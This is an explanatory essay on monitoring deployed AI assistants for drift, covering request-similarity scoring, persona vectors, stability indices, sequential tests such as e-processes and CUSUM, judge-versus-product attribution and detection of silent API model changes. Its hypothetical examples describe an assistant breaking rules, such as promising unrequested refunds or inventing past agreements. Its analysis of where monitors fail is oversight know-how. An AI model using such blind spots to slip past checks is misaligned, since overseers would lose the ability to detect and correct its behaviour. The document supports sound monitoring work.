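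A score above 0.05 counts as aligned, and a score below −0.032 counts as a deviation. A similarity of 0.538 or more to any single unwanted sentence also counts as a deviation. Everything else is neutral. The table applies these rules to two requests, using invented similarity values.

| Request | Wanted sentences | Unwanted sentences | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Check the live page before you report that the release worked" | 0.61, 0.57, 0.53 (mean 0.57) | 0.50, 0.47, 0.44 (mean 0.47) | +0.10 | Aligned |
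| "The server is running, so mark the release as done" | 0.49, 0.46, 0.43 (mean 0.46) | 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 (mean 0.52) | −0.06 | Deviation |

The thresholds can conflict. If the first request's closest unwanted sentence had a similarity of 0.56 instead of 0.50, the score would still be about +0.08, which counts as aligned, but the single match would count as a deviation. Wang chose to average three sentences so that an alarm would need more than one match, and the single-match rule partly undoes this.

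Wang, who develops Compass, also ran its evaluation. The main test used 100 invented requests, 50 aligned and 50 deviating, and measured the area under the ROC curve as the method changed.

| Version | Area under the curve | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract maxims, compared with their average embedding | 0.51 | 55% |
| Maxims rewritten as concrete sentences | 0.79 | 74% |
| Average of the top three matches | 0.79 | 74% |
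| Multilingual embedding model | 0.84 | 77% |
| Ten unwanted sentences added from the test's own errors | 0.92 | 84% |

Most of the gain came from rewriting the reference sentences. The original ones were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", and the method did no better than guessing with them. Wang attributes the improvement to grammar, because a first-person description of a task is closer in form to a user's request than a maxim is. But the rewriting also added concrete content, such as websites, servers and passwords, that requests are likely to mention. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Wang could do so by rewriting the maxims as equally abstract first-person sentences ("I prefer simple solutions") and rerunning the test. Either way, a company shouldn't use the rules from its profile as reference sentences without rewriting them.

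The final rise to 0.92 doesn't show how well Compass would do on new requests. The previous version had classed 23 of the 50 deviating requests as aligned. Wang then rephrased ten of these as unwanted reference sentences and retested on the same 100 requests. Wang acknowledges the problem and treats the 0.92 as an illustration of the design choices.

The ten sentences taken from the test also inflate the estimate of how much the hand-written sentences help. Wang compares the 0.92 with the 0.75 that the same embedding model reached with a generic list of keywords, and credits the hand-written sentences with the whole difference of about 0.17. Without the ten sentences, the difference is about 0.09. With only 50 requests of each kind, the margin of error on an area near 0.8 is also about 0.09 in either direction, so smaller gains, such as the 0.04 from the new embedding model, could be due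 to chance.

A fairer test uses requests from real coding sessions, which a language model labelled as aligned, deviating or neutral. The paper's abstract reports an area of 0.83 on these, but the section on this test says the results will follow and doesn't give the number of requests. No human checked the labels. The test also leaves out neutral requests, which are probably common in practice, so it doesn't measure how often they would raise alarms.

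### What a score for requests shows about replies

Compass scores only what the user writes, so its scores would stay the same if an operator replaced the model with a much worse one and users sent the same requests.

The score is closer to a measure of how much a request resembles an invitation to behave badly. An assistant can decline such an invitation, and it can also break a rule without one. If a customer politely asks when her flight leaves, nothing in her request would trigger an alarm from Compass, even if the assistant answers by promising a refund she didn't ask for.

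Wang's data show how weak the link between alarms and bad replies can be. In a second experiment, six models received 20 deviating requests, and a seventh model scored their replies from 0 to 1 on four kinds of good behaviour, such as refusing to destroy data. Compass raised an alarm for 19 of the 20 requests, but the replies to the original requests, without any warning from Compass, still averaged 0.83. An operator who counted these alarms as faults in the assistant would have greatly overstated the problem.

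The average rose only to 0.84 when the warning was added to the request, which is not a significant change. Resistance to inventing past agreements improved from 0.80 to 0.87 (p < 0.05), but this result would not remain significant after a standard correction for the four kinds of behaviour Wang tested.

Scores for requests can still provide indirect evidence about replies. If more customers write "you promised me my money back", the assistant may have started promising refunds. A rise in alarms could also mean that users are asking for more shortcuts, so someone has to read the replies to find out which.

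An operator could apply the same arithmetic to the replies themselves, using reference sentences written like replies. This would measure the right text, but it would need a new evaluation. Embeddings are also poor at telling a statement from its opposite, as Yadav's test of stored facts showed. "You will get a refund" and "I can't promise that you will get a refund" might receive similar scores, although only the first breaks the rule. Similarity is probably better suited to checking tone than to detecting refund promises.

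### Judges' ratings and persona vectors

A judge can rate tone directly, for example from 0 for cold to 100 for effusive. *Steering at the Source* (2026) averages the judge's 20 most likely numbers, giving more weight to the likelier ones, instead of using only the number the judge writes. If the judge finds 60 and 80 about equally likely, the result lies between them. This method suits small changes because a slight change in a reply can shift the average.

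Ratings depend on the judge. Kruthof found that two judges gave very different violation rates for the same proposals. *ContextEcho* therefore supplements a judge's ratings with a simple output rule that a program can check and with the six countable features of the text. Agreement between these measures is evidence that the outputs have changed, but it doesn't show that people would consider the change a fault.

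Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure a trait inside the model rather than in its text. They use activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes how to build one. For each trait, a language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one prompt in each pair calling for the trait and the other for its opposite. The model under study answers questions with each prompt. A judge scores the answers, and the researchers discard refusals and answers that don't show the intended behaviour. They then average the activations for each side. The difference between the two averages gives the direction of the trait:

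v = mean activation (trait) − mean activation (opposite)

The trait score of a new reply with activation h is its projection onto this direction, h·v / |v|.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose neutral replies average (1, 2) and effusive ones average (4, 6). Then v = (3, 4), with length |v| = 5. The neutral average scores (1·3 + 2·4) / 5 = 2.2, and the effusive average scores 7.2. A new reply with activation (2.8, 4.4) scores 5.2, three-fifths of the way from neutral to effusive.

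The method requires access to the model's weights or activations. The travel company could use it if it ran an open-weight model on its own servers, but not if it used a closed model such as Claude or GPT through an API. The method also works less well for traits that a model refuses to display. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b produced no examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so the researchers had to take the vector from a modified version of the model. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, the first vectors for toxicity and sycophancy did poorly in validation until the researchers generated more answers and switched to a stronger judge.

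Researchers have compared parts of this method with human judgement. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Chen and colleagues validated their judge against human ratings. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people compared pairs of texts for four traits, and each agreed with the judge on about 91% of pairs (109 of 120 and 173 of 190). But the judge had scored one text in each pair below 20 and the other above 70. Agreement would probably be lower on replies that differ by only a few points, as they do in slow drift.

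These comparisons validate the judge that helps to build the vector, but not the vector's score for an ordinary reply. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tests the score more directly. A language model wrote system prompts that called for a trait at five levels of strength, and the vector's score rose roughly in line with the level. This is good evidence that the score reflects degrees of a trait, although the levels came from a language model rather than from people's ratings of replies.

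Some evidence suggests that activations can also help track drift. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) summarises work by Lu and colleagues on an "Assistant Axis", a direction in activation space used to measure how far a model has moved from its usual assistant persona. Movement along this axis predicted persona drift and sometimes coincided with undesirable behaviour. The travel company could use such a score alongside its violation rates, but not in place of them, because an assistant can promise a refund while in its usual persona.

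### The Agent Stability Index and the problem with averages

An operator with several measures may want to combine them into one score. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index for systems of several AI agents. The index combines twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. It sorts them into four groups of three, averages the measures in each group, and then combines the group averages using weights.

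| Group | Measures | Group weight | Weight of each measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | Similarity of outputs, stability of reasoning, calibration of confidence | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Tool use | Choice of tools, their order, their settings | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Coordination between agents | Agreement, efficiency of handovers, keeping to roles | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Behavioural boundaries | Output length, new kinds of error, human interventions | 0.20 | 0.067 |

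The program computes the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Rath's evidence for the index comes from 847 simulated workflows with synthetic labels, without tests on real agents or comparison with human judgement. In the simulation, systems with a low index completed 51% of their tasks and stable systems completed 87%. This result follows from how the simulation models drift, so it doesn't show that the index would fall when a real system got worse. Rath also doesn't specify how to convert some measures that have no upper limit to the scale from 0 to 1.

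The weights are also a problem. If one measure falls from 1 to 0 and the others stay at 1, the index drops by at most 0.10, to 0.90, which triggers no alarm. At least three measures would have to fall to 0 before the index dropped below 0.75. Rath calls the rate of human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", but gives it one of the smallest weights. The index could still be 0.93 if staff had to correct every interaction.

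Any average has this weakness, and an improvement on one measure can completely hide a fault on another. Suppose the travel company averages its compliance with the four rules.

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| No promise of a refund | 98% | 92% |
| Policy cited | 90% | 96% |
| Identity confirmed first | 99% | 99% |
| Neutral tone | 93% | 93% |
| Average | 95% | 95% |

Refund promises have risen from 2% to 8%, but the average across rules hasn't moved because the assistant now cites the policy more often. The company should therefore track each rule separately and set its limit according to how much harm a violation does. An average across customers can hide a fault in the same way, for example if the assistant promises refunds only in Spanish. But tracking more numbers separately makes a false alarm more likely.

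The index also measures change rather than compliance. It compares a system with its own first 20 interactions, so a system that broke a rule at a constant rate from the start would look stable.

### Why a baseline needs repeated runs

Twenty interactions are also too few for a baseline. If an assistant promises refunds in 2% of replies, the chance that none of the first 20 replies contains one is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The baseline would then usually be zero, and the first ordinary promise would look like a change.

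The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Nicholson (2026) measured this in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* by sending each prompt to two unchanged models 20 or 30 times. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely one. The table gives the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs.

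| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0, prompt slightly reworded | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, through an API | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| llama3.1-8b, on the researcher's own hardware | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

At temperature 0, gpt-4o-mini gave about five to seven different answers per prompt, and llama3.1-8b gave two or three. One reason is that servers batch requests and round numbers slightly differently between runs, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely words. At temperature 0.7, nearly every answer was different. The models stayed the same, so this variation, which Nicholson calls "baseline behavioural drift", is not a lasting change.

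These figures describe wording only. Two replies can differ in every sentence and both follow the rules, or differ by one word and contradict each other about refunds. Both models are now old, and newer ones may vary more or less. The results show that a company can't detect drift by checking whether a reply in June is identical to one saved in March.

The company needs to know how much each measure varies when the assistant hasn't changed. Suppose tone scores for replies from an unchanged assistant have a standard deviation of 4 points. A June reply that scores 4 points above a March reply is then ordinary. If the company instead averages 25 independent replies from each month, each average has a standard error of 4/√25 = 0.8 points, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.1. A 4-point gap between the averages is about 3.5 standard errors, which chance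 would rarely produce.

Extra runs in June can't make up for too few in March. With a single reply from March and 25 from June, the standard error of the difference is about 4.1 points, so the same gap would be almost no evidence of a change. The company has to collect the repeated runs while it knows the assistant is working well, because it may not be able to get the old version back later.

The runs should also cover many prompts, because asking one question 25 times shows only how much the answers to that question vary. In Nicholson's test, minor changes to the prompts more than doubled the share of distinct answers at temperature 0, so the baseline should include several wordings of each question. Keeping this set of prompts fixed also means that the replies should not change just because customers start asking about refunds more often, as replies to live traffic will.

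## Deciding when a change is drift, and what changed

Comparing 25 replies from March with 25 from June is a single test, planned in advance. A drift monitor tests again whenever new replies arrive, and each extra test raises the chance of at least one false alarm.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when run once on a system that hasn't changed. Suppose the travel company runs such a test every week on that week's replies. If the weeks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 51% after 14 weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁴) and 93% after a year.

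Testing a running average of all the replies slows the growth in the probability of a false alarm, because successive tests share most of their data, but doesn't stop it. With normally distributed scores and one test after each batch of equal size, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 8% after two tests, 14% after five, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. It keeps rising because the average fluctuates and the company reacts the first time the average crosses the limit, even if it would have crossed back a day later. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated on an endless stream, however stable the model is.

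A company that planned exactly 52 tests could keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5% by dividing 5% by 52 and running each test at about the 0.1% level. It can't do this for a monitor with no end date, because it doesn't know how many tests it will run.

### Evidence as winnings in a fair game

The betting method solves this by accumulating evidence as a gambler accumulates money. The program starts with evidence of 1. After each output, it multiplies the evidence by

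1 + λ·(x − p₀)

Here p₀ is the normal violation rate, x is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean output, and λ is the bet, which the program must choose before it reads x. With a normal rate of 2% and a bet of 5, a violation multiplies the evidence by 1 + 5 × 0.98 = 5.9, and a clean output multiplies it by 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.9.

| Output | Result | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 0.9 | 0.90 |
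| 2 | Violation | 5.9 | 5.31 |
| 3 | Clean | 0.9 | 4.78 |
| 4 | Clean | 0.9 | 4.30 |
| 5 | Clean | 0.9 | 3.87 |
| 6 | Clean | 0.9 | 3.48 |
| 7 | Violation | 5.9 | 20.6 |

As long as the true rate is 2%, the average factor is 0.02 × 5.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. Statisticians call a running total with this property an e-process. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that it ever reaches a threshold b is at most 1/b. With a threshold of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the stream runs and however often someone checks it. In the table, the evidence passes 20 at the seventh output.

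The size of the bet determines which changes the monitor can detect. A bet of 5 suits a rise in the violation rate to 11.8%, because violations are then 5.9 times as likely as normal and clean outputs 0.9 times as likely. The next table gives estimates of how many outputs it takes for the evidence to grow from 1 to 20.

| True violation rate | Bet of 5 | Bet of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Evidence tends to shrink | About 380 |
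| 8% | About 66 | About 83 |
| 12% | About 25 | About 47 |

With a bet of 5, the evidence tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below about 5.6%, so the monitor could easily miss a doubling from 2% to 4%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a badly chosen alternative can leave the evidence powerless to detect a real change. The remedy is to run several bets side by side and average their evidence, which is valid because the average of several fair games is also fair. With two bets, either one must reach 40 instead of 20 to raise an alarm by itself, which takes about 90 more outputs for the bet of 1 at a true rate of 4%.

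### Quiet periods, restarts and CUSUM

The evidence in an e-process shrinks while nothing is wrong. After 100 outputs with the usual two violations, the evidence in the example is 5.9² × 0.9⁹⁸, or about 0.001. It would then take six violations in a row to raise an alarm, instead of two from a fresh start. If the violation rate rose to 8% at that point, the evidence would take about 217 outputs to reach 20, compared with 66 from a fresh start. Every further 100 such outputs before the change would delay the alarm by about 150 more outputs. An assistant that had worked well for a year could misbehave for months before the monitor raised an alarm.

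The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by restarting. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it as

Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

In the classic version, Lₙ is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the latest output at the changed rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. The program works through four steps:

1. Choose the normal rate and the changed rate to look for, such as 2% and 11.8%.
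2. Compute the ratio for each new output. Here it is 0.118/0.02 = 5.9 for a violation and 0.882/0.98 = 0.9 for a clean output, the same factors as for the bet of 5.
3. If the old value is below 1, replace it with 1. Then multiply by the ratio.
4. Raise an alarm if the result reaches the threshold.

Many programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the rule its name. A long period without violations no longer matters, because the old value counts as at least 1 when the next violation arrives.

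Restarting removes the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, because chance will eventually produce enough violations close together. CUSUM instead controls the average run length, which is the average number of outputs before a false alarm. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of at least 20 outputs. The actual average in this example is about 430, because two violations with no more than five clean outputs between them are enough to raise an alarm. A company with 200 replies a week would therefore get a false alarm roughly every two weeks. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 outputs, or nearly a year at that volume, but the monitor would then need about 200 outputs to detect a rise to 8%.

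| | E-process without restarts | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Probability of ever raising a false alarm | Average number of outputs before a false alarm |
| Guarantee with a threshold of 20 | At most 5% | At least 20 outputs |
| Guarantee with a threshold of 10,000 | At most 0.01% | At least 10,000 outputs |
| Effect of a long quiet period | Delays detection | Almost none |

A rule can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a rule that raised an alarm on the first output half the time, and otherwise waited 20,000 outputs, would have an average run length of about 10,000. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that a class of methods called e-detectors excludes such rules. With threshold b, an e-detector's probability of a false alarm within the first t outputs is at most t/b. CUSUM belongs to this class,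 according to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), so with a threshold of 10,000 its probability of a false alarm in the first 200 outputs is at most 2%. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule is also an e-detector. It starts a new bet at every output and adds up the evidence from all the bets, so the total evidence after output n is Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

Restarts are usually better for an assistant that will run indefinitely, because the company can tolerate one false alarm a year more easily than a detection delay that keeps growing. If the rates before and after the change are known, CUSUM also has the shortest worst-case average delay of any rule with the same average run length. An e-process without restarts suits a limited period, such as the first month after a new release, when a false alarm could lead the company to withdraw a sound version.

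The Page–Hinkley test applies the same idea to graded scores such as tone. For each score x, it adds x − m − δ to a running sum, where m is the usual average and δ is a tolerance for changes too small to matter. It raises an alarm when the sum has risen more than h above its lowest point. With a usual tone score of 50, a tolerance of 1 and h = 20, a run of replies scoring 55 adds 4 each time, so the sixth reply raises the alarm. A lasting rise to 50.8 would tend to lower the sum and go unnoticed.

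### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees hold only if the company has set the normal rate correctly. Suppose it sets the rate at 2% when the true rate has always been 3%. The average factor is then 0.03 × 5.9 + 0.97 × 0.9 = 1.05, so the game favours the gambler, and the upper limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm rises from 5% to about 15%. The company can protect itself by setting p₀ somewhat above its estimate, but it will then detect small rises more slowly.

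*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known rate with a calibration set, a sample of outputs from before monitoring starts. Its method also updates its estimate of what has changed as outputs arrive, so nobody has to name the trait in advance. On three datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm level. The false-alarm guarantee is exact only as the calibration set grows without limit. Sets of 30 outputs still worked well in the paper's tests, but they would be too small for a violation as rare as a refund promise.

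An earlier violation also must not make later ones more likely. Replies in the same conversation often fail this condition. If an assistant that has promised a refund repeats the promise in half of its next replies, the average factor after a violation is 3.4 instead of 1, and a single bad conversation can raise an alarm. For this reason, Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statisticians should treat a deployed model's outputs as a dependent process, not as isolated replies. The travel company can remove most of this dependence by recording one verdict per conversation.

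Sometimes no stable baseline exists. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of change detectors on long dialogues in which even the baseline dialogues, which had no planned change, deteriorated. In most configurations, no threshold kept false alarms at 5% for one quality measure. Detectors using the other measures caught at most 11% of the planned changes within 33 turns. In another test, without this background decline, the researchers applied CUSUM thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini to other models, but the detector for the first measure did not transfer. A company that changes its model should therefore recalibrate its thresholds.

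### Separating the judge from the product

The measured violation rate can also rise because the judge has become stricter, for example after a provider updates the judge model or someone edits its scoring prompt. The statistical methods above can detect a change in the scores, but not whether it happened because the product got worse or because the judge changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the product with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled items that the current judge rescores regularly. In the main configuration, the set has 200 items, and the judge rescores one at random after every fifth live item. Changes in the product can't affect these scores because the anchor items and their labels stay the same.

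The program rescales the gap between the judge's score and the human label, both from 0 to 1:

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

The program also computes g₀, the original judge's average over the whole set. After each anchor, it multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ·(g₀ − g) to detect a stricter judge, and reverses the sign to detect a more lenient one. Suppose the original judge agreed with the human labels on average, so g₀ = 0.5, and the new judge scores every anchor 0.25 too low, so g = 0.375. With a bet of λ = 2, the largest allowed in this case, the factor is 1.25. The program runs ten of these processes, one in each direction for each of five qualities, and splits a 10% false-alarm limit among them, so the threshold is 10/0.1 = 100. The evidence passes 100 at the 21st anchor, after 105 live items. In Li's test of a simulated shift of this size with added noise, the median delay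 was 120 items.

A separate monitor checks for falling scores on live items. A cheap judge scores every live item, and the strong judge scores 30% of them. The program combines the two alarms using a guard window of W items.

| Alarm on live items | Alarm on anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No drift |
| Yes | No, or more than W items later | Product |
| Yes | Earlier, or at most W items later | Judge |
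| No | Yes | Judge |

The guard window is necessary because a stricter judge lowers the scores on live items too. If the alarm on live items comes first, the program has to allow time for any alarm on the anchors before it attributes the drop to the product.

Li tested the method on chatbot responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset and summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each condition had 60 runs of 1,200 items, with a change at item 300. In one condition, a newer, smaller Gemini model replaced the original judge, which raised the average score for eight of nine qualities by 0.02 to 0.07. In another, the original judge received a stricter prompt. Li calls the replacement a silent version bump, but the runs drew on stored scores from both judges, and no provider made the change during live use.

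The next table compares three tests on the same anchor scores. Each cell gives the result for HelpSteer2, then TL;DR.

| Test | False alarms without drift | New model detected | Stricter prompt detected | Median delay, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every anchor | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% | 130 / 168 items |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% | 555 / 550 items |
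| Betting method | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% | 498 / 555 items |

The z-test compares recent scores with the baseline and does not correct for repeated testing. It was the fastest, but 16 of its 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 came before the judge had changed. On the same dataset, Page–Hinkley detected the new model in 8% of runs, no more often than it raised an alarm when there was no drift. It also needed 60 drift-free streams to set its threshold, whereas the betting method needed none. But Li tried only one version of Page–Hinkley, and the method's sensitivity depends on its tolerance. A shift of 0.07 in the judge's score is 0.035 on the rescaled gap, so a slightly larger tolerance would hide it.

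### How often the verdict was right

With the new model as judge, the verdict on HelpSteer2 was "judge" in all 60 runs, but the detection rate was 97%, or 58 runs. The other two alarms probably came before the change, since the rate was also 97% for the stricter prompt and the simulated shift. On TL;DR, the verdict was "judge" in 50 runs and "no drift" in ten.

The program never attributed the effect of the new judge model to the product, but Li acknowledges that it hardly could have. The live monitor detects only falling scores, and the new judge was more lenient. The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowers the scores on live items. Half of these 120 runs changed only the judge, and the other half also made the product worse.

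| Guard window | Blamed on the product, HelpSteer2 | Blamed on the product, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the widest window, Li counts 110 of 120 verdicts on HelpSteer2 as correct. The abstract reports 240 of 240 correct on TL;DR, but the results contain only 120 TL;DR runs.

The count of 110 includes 53 runs in which the product had also become worse but the verdict was only "judge". Li defends this rule by arguing that nobody can trust scores from a changed judge. That is reasonable, but a company that read "judge" as "the product is fine" would have been wrong in all 53 runs. The verdict was right in 57 of the 60 runs in which only the judge changed, which is a clearer figure.

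The method was less reliable at finding real declines in the product. When only the product became worse, the method returned "product" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. A "product" verdict can also mean that customers started asking harder questions, which can lower the live scores. The fixed set of prompts described earlier can distinguish harder questions from a decline in the assistant.

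With too few anchors, the program can misidentify the cause of a change, which may be worse than missing the change. With 50 anchors and one rescore every 20 items, it attributed the simulated judge shift to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. It detected the new model in only 7% of runs on each dataset. Li changed the number of anchors and the rescoring rate together, so these results don't show which matters more. The answer affects the budget, because adding anchors requires more human labels, while rescoring more often requires only more calls to the judge.

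The main configuration cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, or 68% to 71% on HelpSteer2 with the widest guard window. A version that cost 21% as much missed most declines in the product. At Li's prices, scoring 200 replies a week with the strong judge costs about 31 cents, so the main configuration would save the travel company about 11 cents a week. The saving matters only with far more traffic, and the estimate leaves out the cost of human labels.

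### What the anchors can miss

The anchor test assumes that the human labels are still valid. If the company decides that a friendlier tone is now acceptable, the old labels are out of date, and an alarm may mean only that the judge follows the new policy. Someone then has to relabel the set. The test also pools all topics, so it is less likely to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as baggage.

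Because the test follows the average gap, it can miss a judge whose score changes cancel out. In Li's data, for example, the new model lowered the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 by only 0.008 but gave a different score to 30% of the items. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends using fixed anchors to decide how to respond to a new judge. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the operator can adjust for the shift. If the judge now ranks items differently, the operator should rescore the old outputs. If it no longer distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, the operator should not use its scores.

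A long period without change probably also weakens the test. In Li's runs, only about 60 anchor scores preceded the change. The program sets its bet from past gaps and doesn't restart. If it averages all those gaps, 100 anchors scored after the judge changes, following 2,000 scored before, would move the average by only about a twentieth of the real shift, and the bet would stay small. An operator could add restarts, but the program would then control the average time to a false alarm instead of the chance of ever raising one.

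### Changes in the model behind an interface

The assistant and its judge often run on models that a provider hosts. The company reaches each one through an endpoint, a network address that accepts prompts and returns text. The provider can change the model, its hidden instructions or the servers without telling anyone. Testing the endpoint directly can reveal such a change before enough violations accumulate to raise an alarm.

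Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers average each token's value over several responses from each of two periods. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two periods' values for each token.

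For example, the averages for three tokens might be −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3 in the second. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S = 0.2. To test whether chance could explain this, the program pools the responses, splits them at random 1,000 times and recomputes S each time. If only 3 of the splits give 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.003.

On 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, the log-probability test had an area under the ROC curve of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test that repeats benchmark questions and 0.670 for one that compares longer outputs. The margins of error for the two best tests overlap, but the log-probability test is much cheaper. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the benchmark questions and $146 with the longer outputs.

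Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Testing each endpoint hourly at the 5% level would have produced about 227 false alarms a day, so they instead compared each 24-hour window with the one before. They flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. This rule would probably miss a change that a provider introduced gradually over several weeks, because no two neighbouring days would differ much.

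Nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, although one added that it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new server software. It needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned.

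*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature 0, a model normally returns the same first token every time, but with a border input it alternates between the tied ones. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, and then only one token appears.

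To find border inputs, the program sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. It samples each of these 50 times as a reference. For each later check, it sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the reference. One prompt would not be enough, because two evenly tied tokens produce three identical answers a quarter of the time by chance. If the answers are independent, all five prompts do so only about once in 1,000 checks.

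The test reached an area of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the best alternative that uses only output text cost $67 to reach 0.88. Tracking log probabilities is still cheaper where an endpoint provides them. About 78% of 131 endpoints had at least one border input, but the researchers excluded expensive endpoints, so the share may differ for the leading commercial models. They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a larger one.

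### When a detected change matters

A test sensitive enough to detect a single step of further training will also detect changes that no customer would notice. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the returned tokens differed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the provider splits text into tokens. But changes to servers can also do harm. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

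Different tests can also disagree about whether anything has changed. *AgentProv* (2026) compares three of them on nine endpoints. A test of the actions a model chooses when using tools found seven endpoints consistent with the advertised model. A test of text found only one consistent, and a test of token rankings found two. Hidden prompts and different templates can alter a model's wording without altering its actions. A change in wording matters to the travel company if it affects tone or refund promises, so the company should rerun its fixed prompts after an interface alarm and compare the violation rates with the baseline.

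The combination of results narrows down the cause.

| What changed | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The assistant's endpoint, and violations on the fixed prompts | The provider's change made the assistant worse |
| Violations on the fixed prompts, but neither the endpoint nor the anchors | An edit to the company's own instructions, record or software |
| Scores on the anchors | The judge |
| Violations in live traffic only | Different questions from customers, or longer conversations |
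| The assistant's endpoint only | A harmless update, or a fault that the company's measures don't cover |

Two causes can coincide, so these are starting points for an investigation. The company should also rule out a legitimate change to the constraint profile.

If the company accepts the new behaviour, it needs a new baseline. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that the company may also have to find new border inputs, because the old ties may no longer exist. Its system avoids this step by using one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint. Some services change too often for these methods to work well. *KBF* (2026) excludes methods based on past behaviour from its tests of relay services, which pass requests on to other providers, because these services change so often that it is difficult to collect a stable history.

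## What false alarms cost

A well-tuned drift monitor may raise one false alarm a year. A checker that compares claims with the record runs on every claim in every reply, and most of those claims are sound, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces frequent false alarms.

### From error rates to precision

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. Of all claims, a share b·d are faulty and flagged, and a share (1 − b)·f are sound and flagged, so

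precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Reader A, one of the fast models in GauntletScore, has a detection rate of about 67% and a false-alarm rate of about 11%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 claims.

| Base rate | Faulty claims | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 3 | 109 | 3% |
| 2% | 20 | 13 | 108 | 11% |
| 10% | 100 | 67 | 99 | 40% |
| 22% | 220 | 147 | 86 | 63% |

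The last row uses the base rate of the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. A checker's alarms can therefore be mostly right on the benchmark but wrong nine times out of ten in use, even though its error rates are the same.

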